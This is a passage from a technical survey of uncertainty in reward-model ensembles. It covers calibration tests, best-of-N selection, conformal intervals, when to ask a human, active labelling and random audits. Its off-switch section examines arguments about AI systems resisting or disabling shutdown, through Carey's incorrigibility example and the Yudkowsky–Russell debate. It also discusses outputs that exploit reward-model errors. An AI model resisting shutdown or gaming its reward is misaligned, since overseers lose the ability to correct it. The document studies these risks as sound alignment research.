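A calibrated spread matches the size of the errors. A spread that ranks well only has to be larger where the errors are larger. Suppose the typical errors on three outputs are 1, 2 and 4 points. Spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 rank the outputs perfectly but are ten times too small. A spread of 2.6 for all three is about right on average but doesn't show which errors are larger. Ranking is enough for a developer who wants to find the riskiest tenth of outputs, as long as setting those outputs aside removes errors faster than correct predictions, a condition Afrin and Shihab point out. A developer needs calibration to estimate how far off a score might be.

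The usual test of calibration groups pairs of outputs by the predicted probability that people will prefer the first. If the predictions in one group average 0.80 and people chose the first output in 74% of those pairs, the gap is 0.06. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs $|B_m|$ in each of the $M$ groups:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed}_m - \text{predicted}_m\,\big|.$$

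*RewardUQ* includes every pair twice, once in each order, because the two outputs have no natural order. A model that always predicts 0.5 then has a calibration error of zero, even though it can't tell which output is better.

*RewardUQ* also tests confidence bounds. If two outputs score 1.5 and 0.5, each plus or minus 0.5, the gap between them could be anywhere from 0 to 2. The predicted probability that people prefer the first output is then 0.73, with a lower bound of 0.50 and an upper bound of 0.88. The test penalizes bounds only when the observed frequency in a group of pairs falls outside them, so bounds of 0 and 1 always pass. Averaging within groups can also hide failures. If people prefer the first output 90% of the time in half of a group's pairs and 30% in the other half, the average is 60%, so an upper bound of 0.7 passes even though it is too low for the first half.

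The spread of models' predictions can rank errors well even when it is badly calibrated. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts how a robot will move. The spread ranked the prediction errors well but was too small for the errors, even one step ahead. Similarly, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement between image classifiers could still predict which classifiers would be more accurate on unfamiliar images, although their stated confidence no longer matched their accuracy.

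### A weak signal in summarisation

An early direct test on language reward models was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher, with between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They started each member of an ensemble as a copy of the same pretrained network with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on people's comparisons of summaries. They also used a form of the resampling described earlier, in which each comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all for a given member.

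The first experiment tested whether disagreement among the ensemble's members could reduce the number of human labels needed. From a pool of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, an algorithm repeatedly drew 16 at random and selected one to have its human label revealed, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One rule selected the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another picked a member at random and selected the comparison to which it gave the highest reward. A third ignored disagreement and selected the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. Over five training runs, none of the rules did significantly better than selecting at random.

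This could have happened because the spread was a poor guide to error, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative, in which case no rule could have helped. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels from those predictions, trained ensembles on some of the labels, and measured how far the ensembles' predicted probabilities were from the first model's. The rank correlation between the members' variance and this error ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that the variance ranked the errors perfectly, and 0 would mean that it was unrelated to them. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

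Gleave and Irving conclude that the spread explained at most 13% of the variation in error. That makes the result sound slightly worse than it is, because even a perfect spread predicts only the typical size of an error, and each actual error is a single draw. *POETS* (2026) makes this point about the correlation between predicted variance and squared error. If $V$ is the predicted variance and each error is $\sqrt{V}$ times a draw from a standard normal distribution, the correlation is

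$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)+2\,\mathbb{E}[V]^2}} \;<\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

If the standard deviation of $V$ equals its mean, the correlation is 0.45. Gleave and Irving used a rank correlation and a different measure of error, so this limit doesn't apply directly to their result, but 0.36 may be closer to the best achievable correlation than it looks. The failure to save on labelling doesn't depend on this argument.

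Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network, and suggested pretraining several smaller networks instead. Staying close to the pretrained network lets a reward model learn from few comparisons, but it also keeps the members alike. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles from separate pretraining runs were more robust, which fits this explanation, but they didn't measure whether disagreement predicted errors any better. Gleave and Irving's 2022 results come from a single task and very small models. The 417-million-parameter reward models matched human choices on only about 62% of the Reddit test comparisons.

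### A wider comparison

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is much broader. It tests the four methods described earlier, which are two kinds of ensemble, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The team started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork models that their developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained these on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

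For Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. These errors are low partly because the team, when choosing settings, first discarded any with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data from the smallest dataset. Across all the models tested, the bound error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

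No method was consistently best. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Smaller models mostly predicted values near 0.5 but were also slightly overconfident on the pairs where they were more certain.

The ranking of the methods is weak evidence about the spread, because it also depends on accuracy. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. If $a$ is the share of pairs the model gets right, $t$ the share it gets right confidently and $f$ the share it gets wrong confidently, the ranking score is

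$$\frac{t}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{f}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

The table applies this to three invented models that are all right on 80% of pairs.

| | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread predicts errors | 50% | 25% | 0.34 |
| Spread unrelated to errors | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Spread always zero | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |

The model that never expresses uncertainty ranks first on *RewardUQ*'s score. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs, and also reports confident right and confident wrong predictions separately. A more serious limit, which it also states, is that it didn't test any method while a language model was training against the reward. It left this out deliberately, to measure the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning.

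### When a search chooses the outputs

Good calibration on held-out comparisons doesn't carry over to outputs that a search has chosen for their high scores, even if the search chooses from the same kind of outputs as those in the comparisons. Suppose an ensemble's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the ensemble's spread matches that figure. An interval of 1.96 points either side of the score then contains the true value for 95% of outputs. If a developer generates 64 equally good outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that output is the most overrated of the 64, and its interval misses the true value 80% of the time. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the interval still misses about a third of the time.

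Average measures also give almost no weight to the outputs that a search chooses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the expected quality of the output chosen from $N$ candidates as

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs whose scores are higher than a fraction $u$ of the scores for that prompt. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. If 60% of answers are normally correct but only 20% of those in the top 1%, a test on all the answers would hardly register the difference, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. It would lower the accuracy of the selected answers by 19 points.

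In practice, such failures were rare. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as answers overall. All six exceptions were on a programming task. On that task, choosing the program that the reward model Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing one at random.

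Ordinary tests were also more useful than one might expect from the mathematics. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where choosing from fewer candidates would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a measure based on the top-scoring answers reached 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97, but both require known correct answers. A measure that used only the scores reached 0.36, which is not clearly different from chance. The study tested single reward models, so it doesn't show whether disagreement among the members of an ensemble would have predicted where fewer candidates help.

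*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tried to correct the robot ensemble's spread by multiplying it by a factor fitted separately for each forecast length. On the original model, intervals of one spread either side of the forecast then contained the truth about as often as they should, but intervals of two spreads did not. The evidence was mixed on episodes that the model had never seen. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because it changes the outputs and can favor those that exploit the model's errors. The study didn't test the correction under these conditions, since it didn't train a robot controller against the model.

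### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction builds intervals that contain the truth at a stated rate, even if the underlying model is poor. To get 90% coverage, a developer could set aside 99 outputs with known ratings and calculate how much the model's interval for each output would have to widen to contain its rating. The developer then widens every new interval by the 90th smallest of these amounts.

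This works if the new output is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The widening the new output needs is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a reward model that predicts quantiles of the rating, such as the values the rating should fall below 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The method counts how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles an interval must include to reach the required coverage, so the intervals are wide wherever the model predicts that ratings will vary.

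The basic guarantee holds only on average across outputs. If a tenth of outputs are unusual, intervals that cover 45% of those and 95% of the rest still cover 90% overall. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches the stated rate for almost every individual output as calibration data grows without limit, provided that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones and the ratings for each output have a single-peaked distribution.

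Even the basic guarantee fails under optimisation, because outputs chosen for high scores are not exchangeable with ordinary ones. For best-of-64, a developer could restore the guarantee by collecting ratings for outputs that won a best-of-64 selection on similar prompts. The developer could instead give more weight to high-scoring outputs in an ordinary sample, but a sample of 1,000 would then be only about as informative as 31 selected outputs. In reinforcement learning, the language model changes with every update, so the developer would have to keep collecting new ratings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe changes in the outputs could make their intervals unreliable, and they leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work.

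One experiment tested whether the uncertainty estimates were larger where the errors on held-out ratings were larger, by measuring the average squared error on the half of the outputs about which each method was most certain.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Deep ensemble, most certain half | Pan and colleagues' method, most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
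| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

The ensemble made smaller errors on the half of outputs it was most certain about than an ordinary model made on a random half. This is encouraging, but the improvement on UltraFeedback is less impressive than it looks, because the ensemble seems to have been most certain about outputs with similar ratings, where even a crude guess would be fairly close. The share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained rose only from 56% to 63%. Together with the squared errors, these figures imply that the ratings had a variance of about 1.3 in the half the ensemble was most certain about, compared with 3.4 in the random half.

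### One model standing in for the truth

Climate scientists have no observations of the rest of the century, so they test their projection methods against a model instead, as Abramowitz and colleagues describe. They remove one model from the ensemble and treat its output as the real climate. They use the removed model's simulated past to select or weight the other models, then check the resulting projection against its simulated future. They repeat this with each model in turn.

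A method for choosing models can work on past data but not on the future. In one study, choosing a subset of climate models by how well they matched average temperatures between 1956 and 2013 also improved projections up to 2100, but choosing them by how well they matched the temperature trend improved only the fit to the past.

Abramowitz and colleagues call this kind of test necessary but not sufficient, because a bias shared by all the models makes them resemble each other more than they resemble the real climate. They recommend removing near-duplicate models first, since these make the test too easy for the same reason.

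Shared error cancels completely in such a test. In the earlier notation, member $j$'s score is $q + c + u_j$, where $q$ is true quality, $c$ the shared error and $u_j$ the individual error. If member $k$ stands in for the truth, the apparent error of the other members' mean is

$$(q + c + \bar u_{-k}) - (q + c + u_k) = \bar u_{-k} - u_k,$$

where $\bar u_{-k}$ is the average individual error of the others. Ensemble B from the previous section had five members, with a shared error variance of 4 and an individual error variance of 0.1. In this test, the mean of four members would typically seem to be off by $\sqrt{0.1 + 0.1/4}$, or 0.35 points. The spread would predict this correctly, so the ensemble would seem perfectly calibrated. In reality, the mean would typically be off by two points.

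Gleave and Irving's test that treated a reward model's labels as the truth has a similar weakness. If that reward model had learned a bias from people's comparisons, an ensemble that learned the same bias from its labels would be scored as correct. Failures in such tests are therefore more informative than successes. If disagreement within the ensemble can't predict errors when another reward model defines the truth, it is unlikely to do better when the truth is what people would want after careful thought.

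Developers could still use the method to test the spread under optimisation. They could label comparisons with one reward model, train an ensemble on the labels, optimise a language model against the ensemble, and check whether the ensemble's spread grows as the labelling model's scores fall. Gao and colleagues' experiments with a "gold" reward model provide most of the set-up. The labelling model should have a different base model from the ensemble, for the same reason climate scientists remove near-duplicates.

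### What the tests count as an error

All these tests need a standard of correctness, and that standard is often a record of preferences. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the "ground truth" is usually a win rate, which is how often human labellers or a strong language model prefer an output to a reference output. An AI system produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so an "error" on that dataset is a difference from that system's ratings. Gui and colleagues used answers that a program can check, but programming and mathematics problems reveal little about people's values.

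Recorded preferences are mainly evidence about estimation uncertainty and can't show whether the labellers were right. Testing against them can make a useful warning look like a mistake. Gleave and Irving describe work by Ziegler and colleagues, who collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and found that their model just learned to copy an article's opening sentences. Ziegler and colleagues thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was a quick sign of accuracy. Suppose four members of an ensemble learn to prefer copied sentences, and the fifth learns to prefer summaries that cover the whole article. The fifth member's disagreement increases the spread on the pairs where the labellers were too hasty. A test against their labels would count the four as right and the large spread as a false alarm.

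## Asking a human when reward models disagree

Someone with time to read the whole article could tell that the fifth member was right about the summaries. A developer who can ask such a person only needs the spread to identify cases where an answer is worth the effort of getting it, so the spread doesn't have to predict errors especially well.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an AI system can take an action or do nothing, and three reward models score the action at +3, +1 and −2 relative to doing nothing. The scores have to be relative because a raw score has no meaningful zero. If each score is equally likely to be right, the average value of acting is $(3+1-2)/3$, or 0.67. If the system first asks a person who vetoes bad actions, the −2 becomes 0 and the average rises to 1.33. If asking reduces that by 0.2, the result is 1.13, which is still more than 0.67, so the system should ask.

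In general, if $U$ is the value of the action relative to doing nothing and $c$ is the cost of asking, the net value of a query is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) - c.$$

The first term is the expected value if the person always makes the right choice, and the second is the highest expected value the system can achieve on its own. Here the net value is $1.33-0.67-0.2$, or about 0.47.

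This value depends on more than the spread. Scores of +8, +4 and +1 have a standard deviation of 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the first three, but all of them favour acting. By these scores, no answer could change the decision, so asking would only lose 0.2. The value also depends on the average score. If $U$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0, asking is worth the loss of 0.2 once the standard deviation exceeds 0.5. With a mean of 2, the standard deviation has to exceed about 2.1. Asking whenever the spread passes a fixed threshold therefore means asking too often about clearly good actions and too seldom about close calls.

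Now suppose all three members score the action at +2, but its true value is −5. By the formula, asking is worth 1.8 and acting is worth 2, so the system acts and loses 5. If it had asked, it would have lost only 0.2. The calculation is correct given the scores, but because all three are positive, it gives no weight to the possibility that the action is bad.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used almost the same calculation to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person. It can announce the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. If the person switches it off exactly when the action would be harmful, the advantage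 of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}.$$

With the scores +3, +1 and −2, the two terms are 1.33 and 0.67, so waiting is worth an extra 0.67. This matches the earlier result, except that the game subtracts nothing for asking the human. The advantage of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone even without being programmed to obey.

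The reason to wait depends on the person's judgment. If the person's choice had nothing to do with the value of the action, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options, acting immediately or shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Most people judge better than a toddler but still make mistakes. The paper assumes that a person allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. In the three-member example with $\beta=1$, the person would block the +3 action 5% of the time and allow the −2 action 12% of the time. Asking would be worth 0.92 after subtracting the penalty for asking, which is more than the 0.67 from acting. With $\beta=3$, the two error rates would be 27% and 34%, and asking would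 be worth only 0.50, so the robot should act.

The person also needs to see the information that matters. Someone who reads only the summary of a contract may approve a clause they would have rejected. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to a person and an assistant who each see only part of the situation. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system that is uncertain about someone's preferences will respect their requests to shut down. Two of these conditions are that the system knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

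Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot can be too uncertain to be of much use or too confident to be easily corrected. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person is not fully rational. An ensemble of reward models whose spread is too small pushes a system towards having no uncertainty.

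### When the model of preferences is wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are sound, if incomplete. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they aren't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is.)

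In Carey's example, the person has a hidden preference $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ (2 or −50), and a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the system values the risky action at $2+52\theta$ (2 or 54). The faulty system is still very uncertain about the person's preference, but both values are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the system calculates no benefit from obeying it. One game in twenty therefore ends in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average.

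A system would be in the same position if all three members scored a harmful action at +2, or if they scored it at +8, +4 and +1. The second set of scores varies widely, but all three are positive when they should be negative.

Carey's first remedy is to program the system to shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown. This gives the person 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a system that can plan a way around the shutdown button may do so. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, for example on one small module that people have verified, rather than on the whole model of human values being right.

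Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a related objection that doesn't depend on a programming error. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it would rather keep running, learn that they like red, and make red paperclips. More generally, a system can always consider avoiding shutdown, learning everything worth learning, and then acting on its best estimate. Once it expects that no answer would change its choice, asking takes time and brings no benefit. If it can foresee that point, it may have a reason to resist shutdown now.

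Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, replied that the paperclip example assumes an AI certain of something terrible. He argued that this could happen only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better account of human values. An AI with broader beliefs would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell added that if the AI had ruled out the exact truth but still considered an account 0.1% different from it, people would get at least 99.9% of the possible value.

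Yudkowsky answered that a system doesn't need to be certain before it stops asking, only to expect that no further evidence is worth gathering. By then, he argued, any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would have settled far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about values matters only while there is still something to learn, but doesn't find Yudkowsky's objection very compelling.

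For today's reward models, Yudkowsky's premise is the more plausible one. In the earlier example of raters with opposite tastes in length, more comparisons made the ensemble's members agree more closely on a prediction that was off by more than 20 percentage points. However, the conclusion about resisting shutdown applies to a system that makes plans to protect its goals, and a rule that forwards some outputs to reviewers makes no plans. The milder consequence for such a rule is that it forwards fewer outputs as training goes on and the members come to agree, whether or not they have learned what people want.

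### Choosing which comparisons to label

So far each human answer has settled a single decision, but developers more often ask people in order to improve the reward models, so that one answer affects the scores of many later outputs. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) traces the use of disagreement for this purpose to "query by committee", which Seung and colleagues introduced in 1992. The method selects for labeling the examples on which a committee of models disagrees.

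Suppose 1,024 rules fit all the labels so far, and exactly one is correct. A question on which they all agree rules out none. A question that divides the remaining rules evenly rules out half, whatever the answer, so ten such questions are enough to find the correct rule. This depends on every answer being right and on the correct rule being among the 1,024.

Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed to label, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. For comparison, they also trained with randomly chosen pairs. These tests used artificial labels computed from the true reward, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving read the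 same results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks, but when they tried choosing by disagreement for summaries, it saved no labels. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and wrote that ideally they would choose questions by the expected value of the information.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. An agent playing Pong, for example, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies became very long. Asking a human about the agent's latest behaviour revealed such problems.

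Later studies also had mixed results. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that choosing questions by disagreement helped with some robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, and made no difference with others. *LEMUR* (2026) selected the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed and reported a modest gain over random selection. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered considerably more than the choice of questions.

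The largest reported savings come from work on language models. Melikidze and colleagues collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 30 language models and used an ensemble to choose two answers for a language-model judge to compare. They then trained a language model and a reward model on these comparisons. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on standard benchmarks.

| How the method chose each pair | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
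|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large quality gap, using random draws from the ensemble | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large quality gap, using the ensemble's confidence bounds | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, chosen by methods that used an ensemble to look for large gaps in quality, outperformed models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. But choosing the pairs where the ensemble's predictions were most uncertain was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning. For reward models, it was better than random choice by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that the team treats as a real difference.

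*AERO* is better evidence for disagreement itself. The method generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of the ensemble votes for the best one. The prompts with the most divided votes go to an "oracle", which compares two of the answers. The ensemble labels the other prompts. In tests on three small and medium-sized language models, *AERO* used 30 to 40% fewer oracle queries than the most similar earlier method. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a separate judge, one of the three models did better than it had with the earlier method, and the other two did about the same.

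Singhal and colleagues also tried choosing the prompts for the oracle at random, keeping the share of prompts and everything else the same. Choosing by disagreement gave better results in all three pairs of training runs. The gain therefore came from which prompts went to the oracle, not just from letting the ensemble label some prompts.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, found a similar benefit in mathematics. They trained a model to find the first mistake in a worked solution, and labeled only the solutions where the ensemble's heads disagreed or their average prediction was not confident. With half the labels, the model matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions, and scored 3.3 percentage points higher than one trained on a random half. Using disagreement and low confidence together worked better than either alone.

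### Why the results differ

One important difference is who answers the questions. The oracle in *AERO* is a fixed reward model that always gives the same answer about a given pair. Duan and colleagues used a language model to check mathematical steps, which are either right or wrong. In both cases a single answer settles the question, much as in the ideal case of query by committee.

People's answers about preferences are less decisive. Suppose one reward model predicts that 90% of people will choose the first output and another predicts 10%. One person's choice changes the odds between the two predictions by a factor of nine. If the models predict 60% and 40%, it changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. On average, about 22 answers in the second case provide as much evidence as one in the first.

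Some measures of disagreement ignore this difference. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes a rule that scores each pair of outputs by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of members that favour the first output. With two members, a pair gets the maximum score of 0.25 whether they predict 51% and 49% or 90% and 10%. The paper's alternative is information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. By the formula for epistemic uncertainty given earlier, the expected gain is 0.0002 nats when the members predict 51% and 49%, and 0.37 nats when they predict 90% and 10%.

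The spread can also be large because people disagree. If ten people judge each pair and every member trains on its own resample of their answers, the members' predictions will scatter by about 0.16 on a pair that splits people evenly, but by only 0.07 on a pair where 95% agree. A rule that selects pairs with a large spread will keep choosing the evenly split ones, although more answers won't make people agree. Gleave and Irving suspect that selecting the pairs with predictions closest to 0.5 causes a similar problem. In their data, the randomness in people's choices varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to obscure what the model could still learn.

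Labels from a crowd may cause a similar problem. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mostly used artificial labels, but also tried labels from a crowd. It suggests that the crowd's preferences may have fallen into several distinct groups, which the methods it tested may not capture well.

*AERO* removes pairs for which the members' typical prediction is between 29% and 71%, to avoid wasting queries on ambiguous comparisons. This is a reasonable way to save labels, but when a question divides people, someone may still have to decide whose preference the system should follow, and another label for the pair won't settle that.

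The number of comparisons available to choose from also matters. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) collected 100 comparisons from each of six people about paths through a maze. Selecting by disagreement did slightly worse than random selection when a method could choose 15 comparisons from one person's 100, but slightly better when it could choose from all 600. With a far larger pool of artificial labels, disagreement consistently did better. A small pool may contain few comparisons that are much more informative than the rest.

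Training on prompts that divide an ensemble might help for reasons other than the disagreement, since those prompts may also be longer or harder. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose comparing such training with two controls. One does the same amount of training without targeting disagreement, and the other uses examples with the same distribution of ensemble scores but ignores how much the members disagree. *AERO* included a random control similar to the first but had no equivalent of the second.

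*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a more principled rule and proves a guarantee on how many labels it needs for a given problem. Like other such rules, the rule assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula or something close to it.

### When disagreement is a sound reason to ask

How much a person's answer helps depends on how wrong the ensemble is likely to be. Suppose the error in a person's judgment of an output has variance $h$ and is independent of the error in the ensemble's mean score, which has variance $v$. The best weighted average of the judgment and the mean score then has error variance $vh/(v+h)$.

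In the earlier example, ensemble A had no shared error and ensemble B had a large one. The error variance of the mean score was 0.20 for A and 4.02 for B. If $h$ is 1, asking a person reduces A's error variance to 0.17 and B's to 0.80. Asking is far more useful for B, but B's expected spread is only 0.08, compared with 0.80 for A. If we asked only where the spread is large, we would ask about A's outputs and skip B's.

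The first condition for using disagreement as a trigger to ask a human is that the reward models' errors are mostly not shared. This usually won't hold across all outputs, but it may hold for a particular kind. If reward models built on Llama and Gemma rank two pieces of careers advice in opposite orders because of differences inherited from pretraining, at least one ranking probably doesn't match people's preferences, and a person's answer can help show which.

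The second condition is that the answer would reduce the uncertainty. A few well-chosen answers can decide between the length rule and the accuracy rule from the earlier example, but they can't resolve real disagreement among raters or identify a better output when neither is better.

The third is that the person knows something the ensemble doesn't, and doesn't share its bias. Suppose the true value of an action is equally likely to be +3, +1 or −2, but the person overrates it by three points. The person then approves the action even when it is harmful. Asking is worth $0.67 - 0.2 = 0.47$, where 0.2 is the deduction for asking, while acting without asking is worth 0.67.

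Reward models learn some of their biases from people, so if the developer asked the hurried labellers about the copied summaries again, they would usually repeat their mistake. The developer could instead ask people who have read the article and have ten minutes to decide. For a medical answer, it could ask a doctor.

### Asking when the spread is large, and not asking when it is small

Developers use the spread in reward models' scores to decide both when to ask a person and when not to, and the two uses need different evidence. Asking because the spread is large wastes one question if it was a false alarm, but skipping the question because the spread is small can let through the worst action the ensemble might approve.

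Suppose that most of the actions that all members score at +2 really are worth 2, but a share $p$ are worth −5. Asking a human about each of these actions lowers the reward by 0.2 and avoids an average loss of $5p$, so asking is worthwhile if $p$ is above 4%. We can't tell from the members' scores whether $p$ is that high, because the scores look the same whether or not the members share an error. For comparison, when Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

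*AERO* and the method of Duan and colleagues both don't ask a human when the spread among the reward models is small. Duan and colleagues leave these cases out of training. Singhal and colleagues use the ensemble's own labels for them to train the language model, but not the ensemble, which would then be learning from its own guesses. If all the reward models make the same mistake on one of these prompts, the language model is trained on it without anyone checking it.

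The shortcut did no visible harm in their experiments. When they also sent the oracle the prompts on which the ensemble's most confident label still fell below a threshold, the number of queries rose from about 27,000 to 38,000 and the results were slightly worse. However, the extra rule relied on the ensemble's confidence, so it could not target prompts on which the members were all confidently wrong. The oracle was also a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have rejected the labels.

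### Random audits

The simplest way to estimate $p$ is to ask about a random sample of the outputs that the rule would have skipped. Suppose the members agree on 10,000 actions like those above, and the developer has people check 200 of them, at a cost of 40. If 18 turn out to be harmful, the estimate is 9%, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 13%. That is above 4%, the level at which asking about every action becomes worthwhile. Without checks, the developer would expect to lose about 4,500 on the harmful actions, while checking everything would cost 2,000. If none of the 200 is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the share is below 1.5%, and can reasonably keep skipping these questions.

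The sample has to be random because any rule based on the members' scores could miss the errors they share. It doesn't have to be uniform, though. A developer who worries most about high-scoring outputs could check 10% of those and 1% of the others, then count each error in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 100. The checkers should be more careful or better informed than the original labellers and should not see the ensemble's scores, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

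Audits also address part of Carey's objection. Outputs are chosen for checking at random, so some are checked even when the reward models are wrong in a way that makes asking look pointless. The developer can then train the ensemble on the answers to correct it in cases where it was confidently wrong. In the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts described earlier, known answers to 1% of the problems were enough to keep training fairly stable. But the developer has to keep auditing as the language model changes, since a low error rate on last month's outputs may not hold for this month's.

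Audits work much less well for rare disasters. If a harmful action causes a loss of 500 instead of 5, asking a person is worthwhile once the share of harmful actions exceeds 0.04%. The developer would need to check about 7,500 actions and find none harmful to be 95% confident that the share is below that. For actions with stakes this high, such as deleting a company's records, it makes more sense to require a person's approval every time, however closely the reward models agree.

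## Acting cautiously where reward models disagree

In one reinforcement learning run, an ensemble of reward models may score hundreds of thousands of outputs, far too many for people to check. Developers often lower the reward for outputs the reward models disagree on, so that the language model learns to avoid them. The lowered score is called a pessimistic reward.

### Rules for lowering the reward

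The simplest rule uses the lowest score that any member of the ensemble gives. Coste and colleagues argue that this prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output. If five members each overrate 20% of outputs, and do so independently, all five overrate the same output only 0.03% of the time. If they always overrate the same outputs, this happens 20% of the time.

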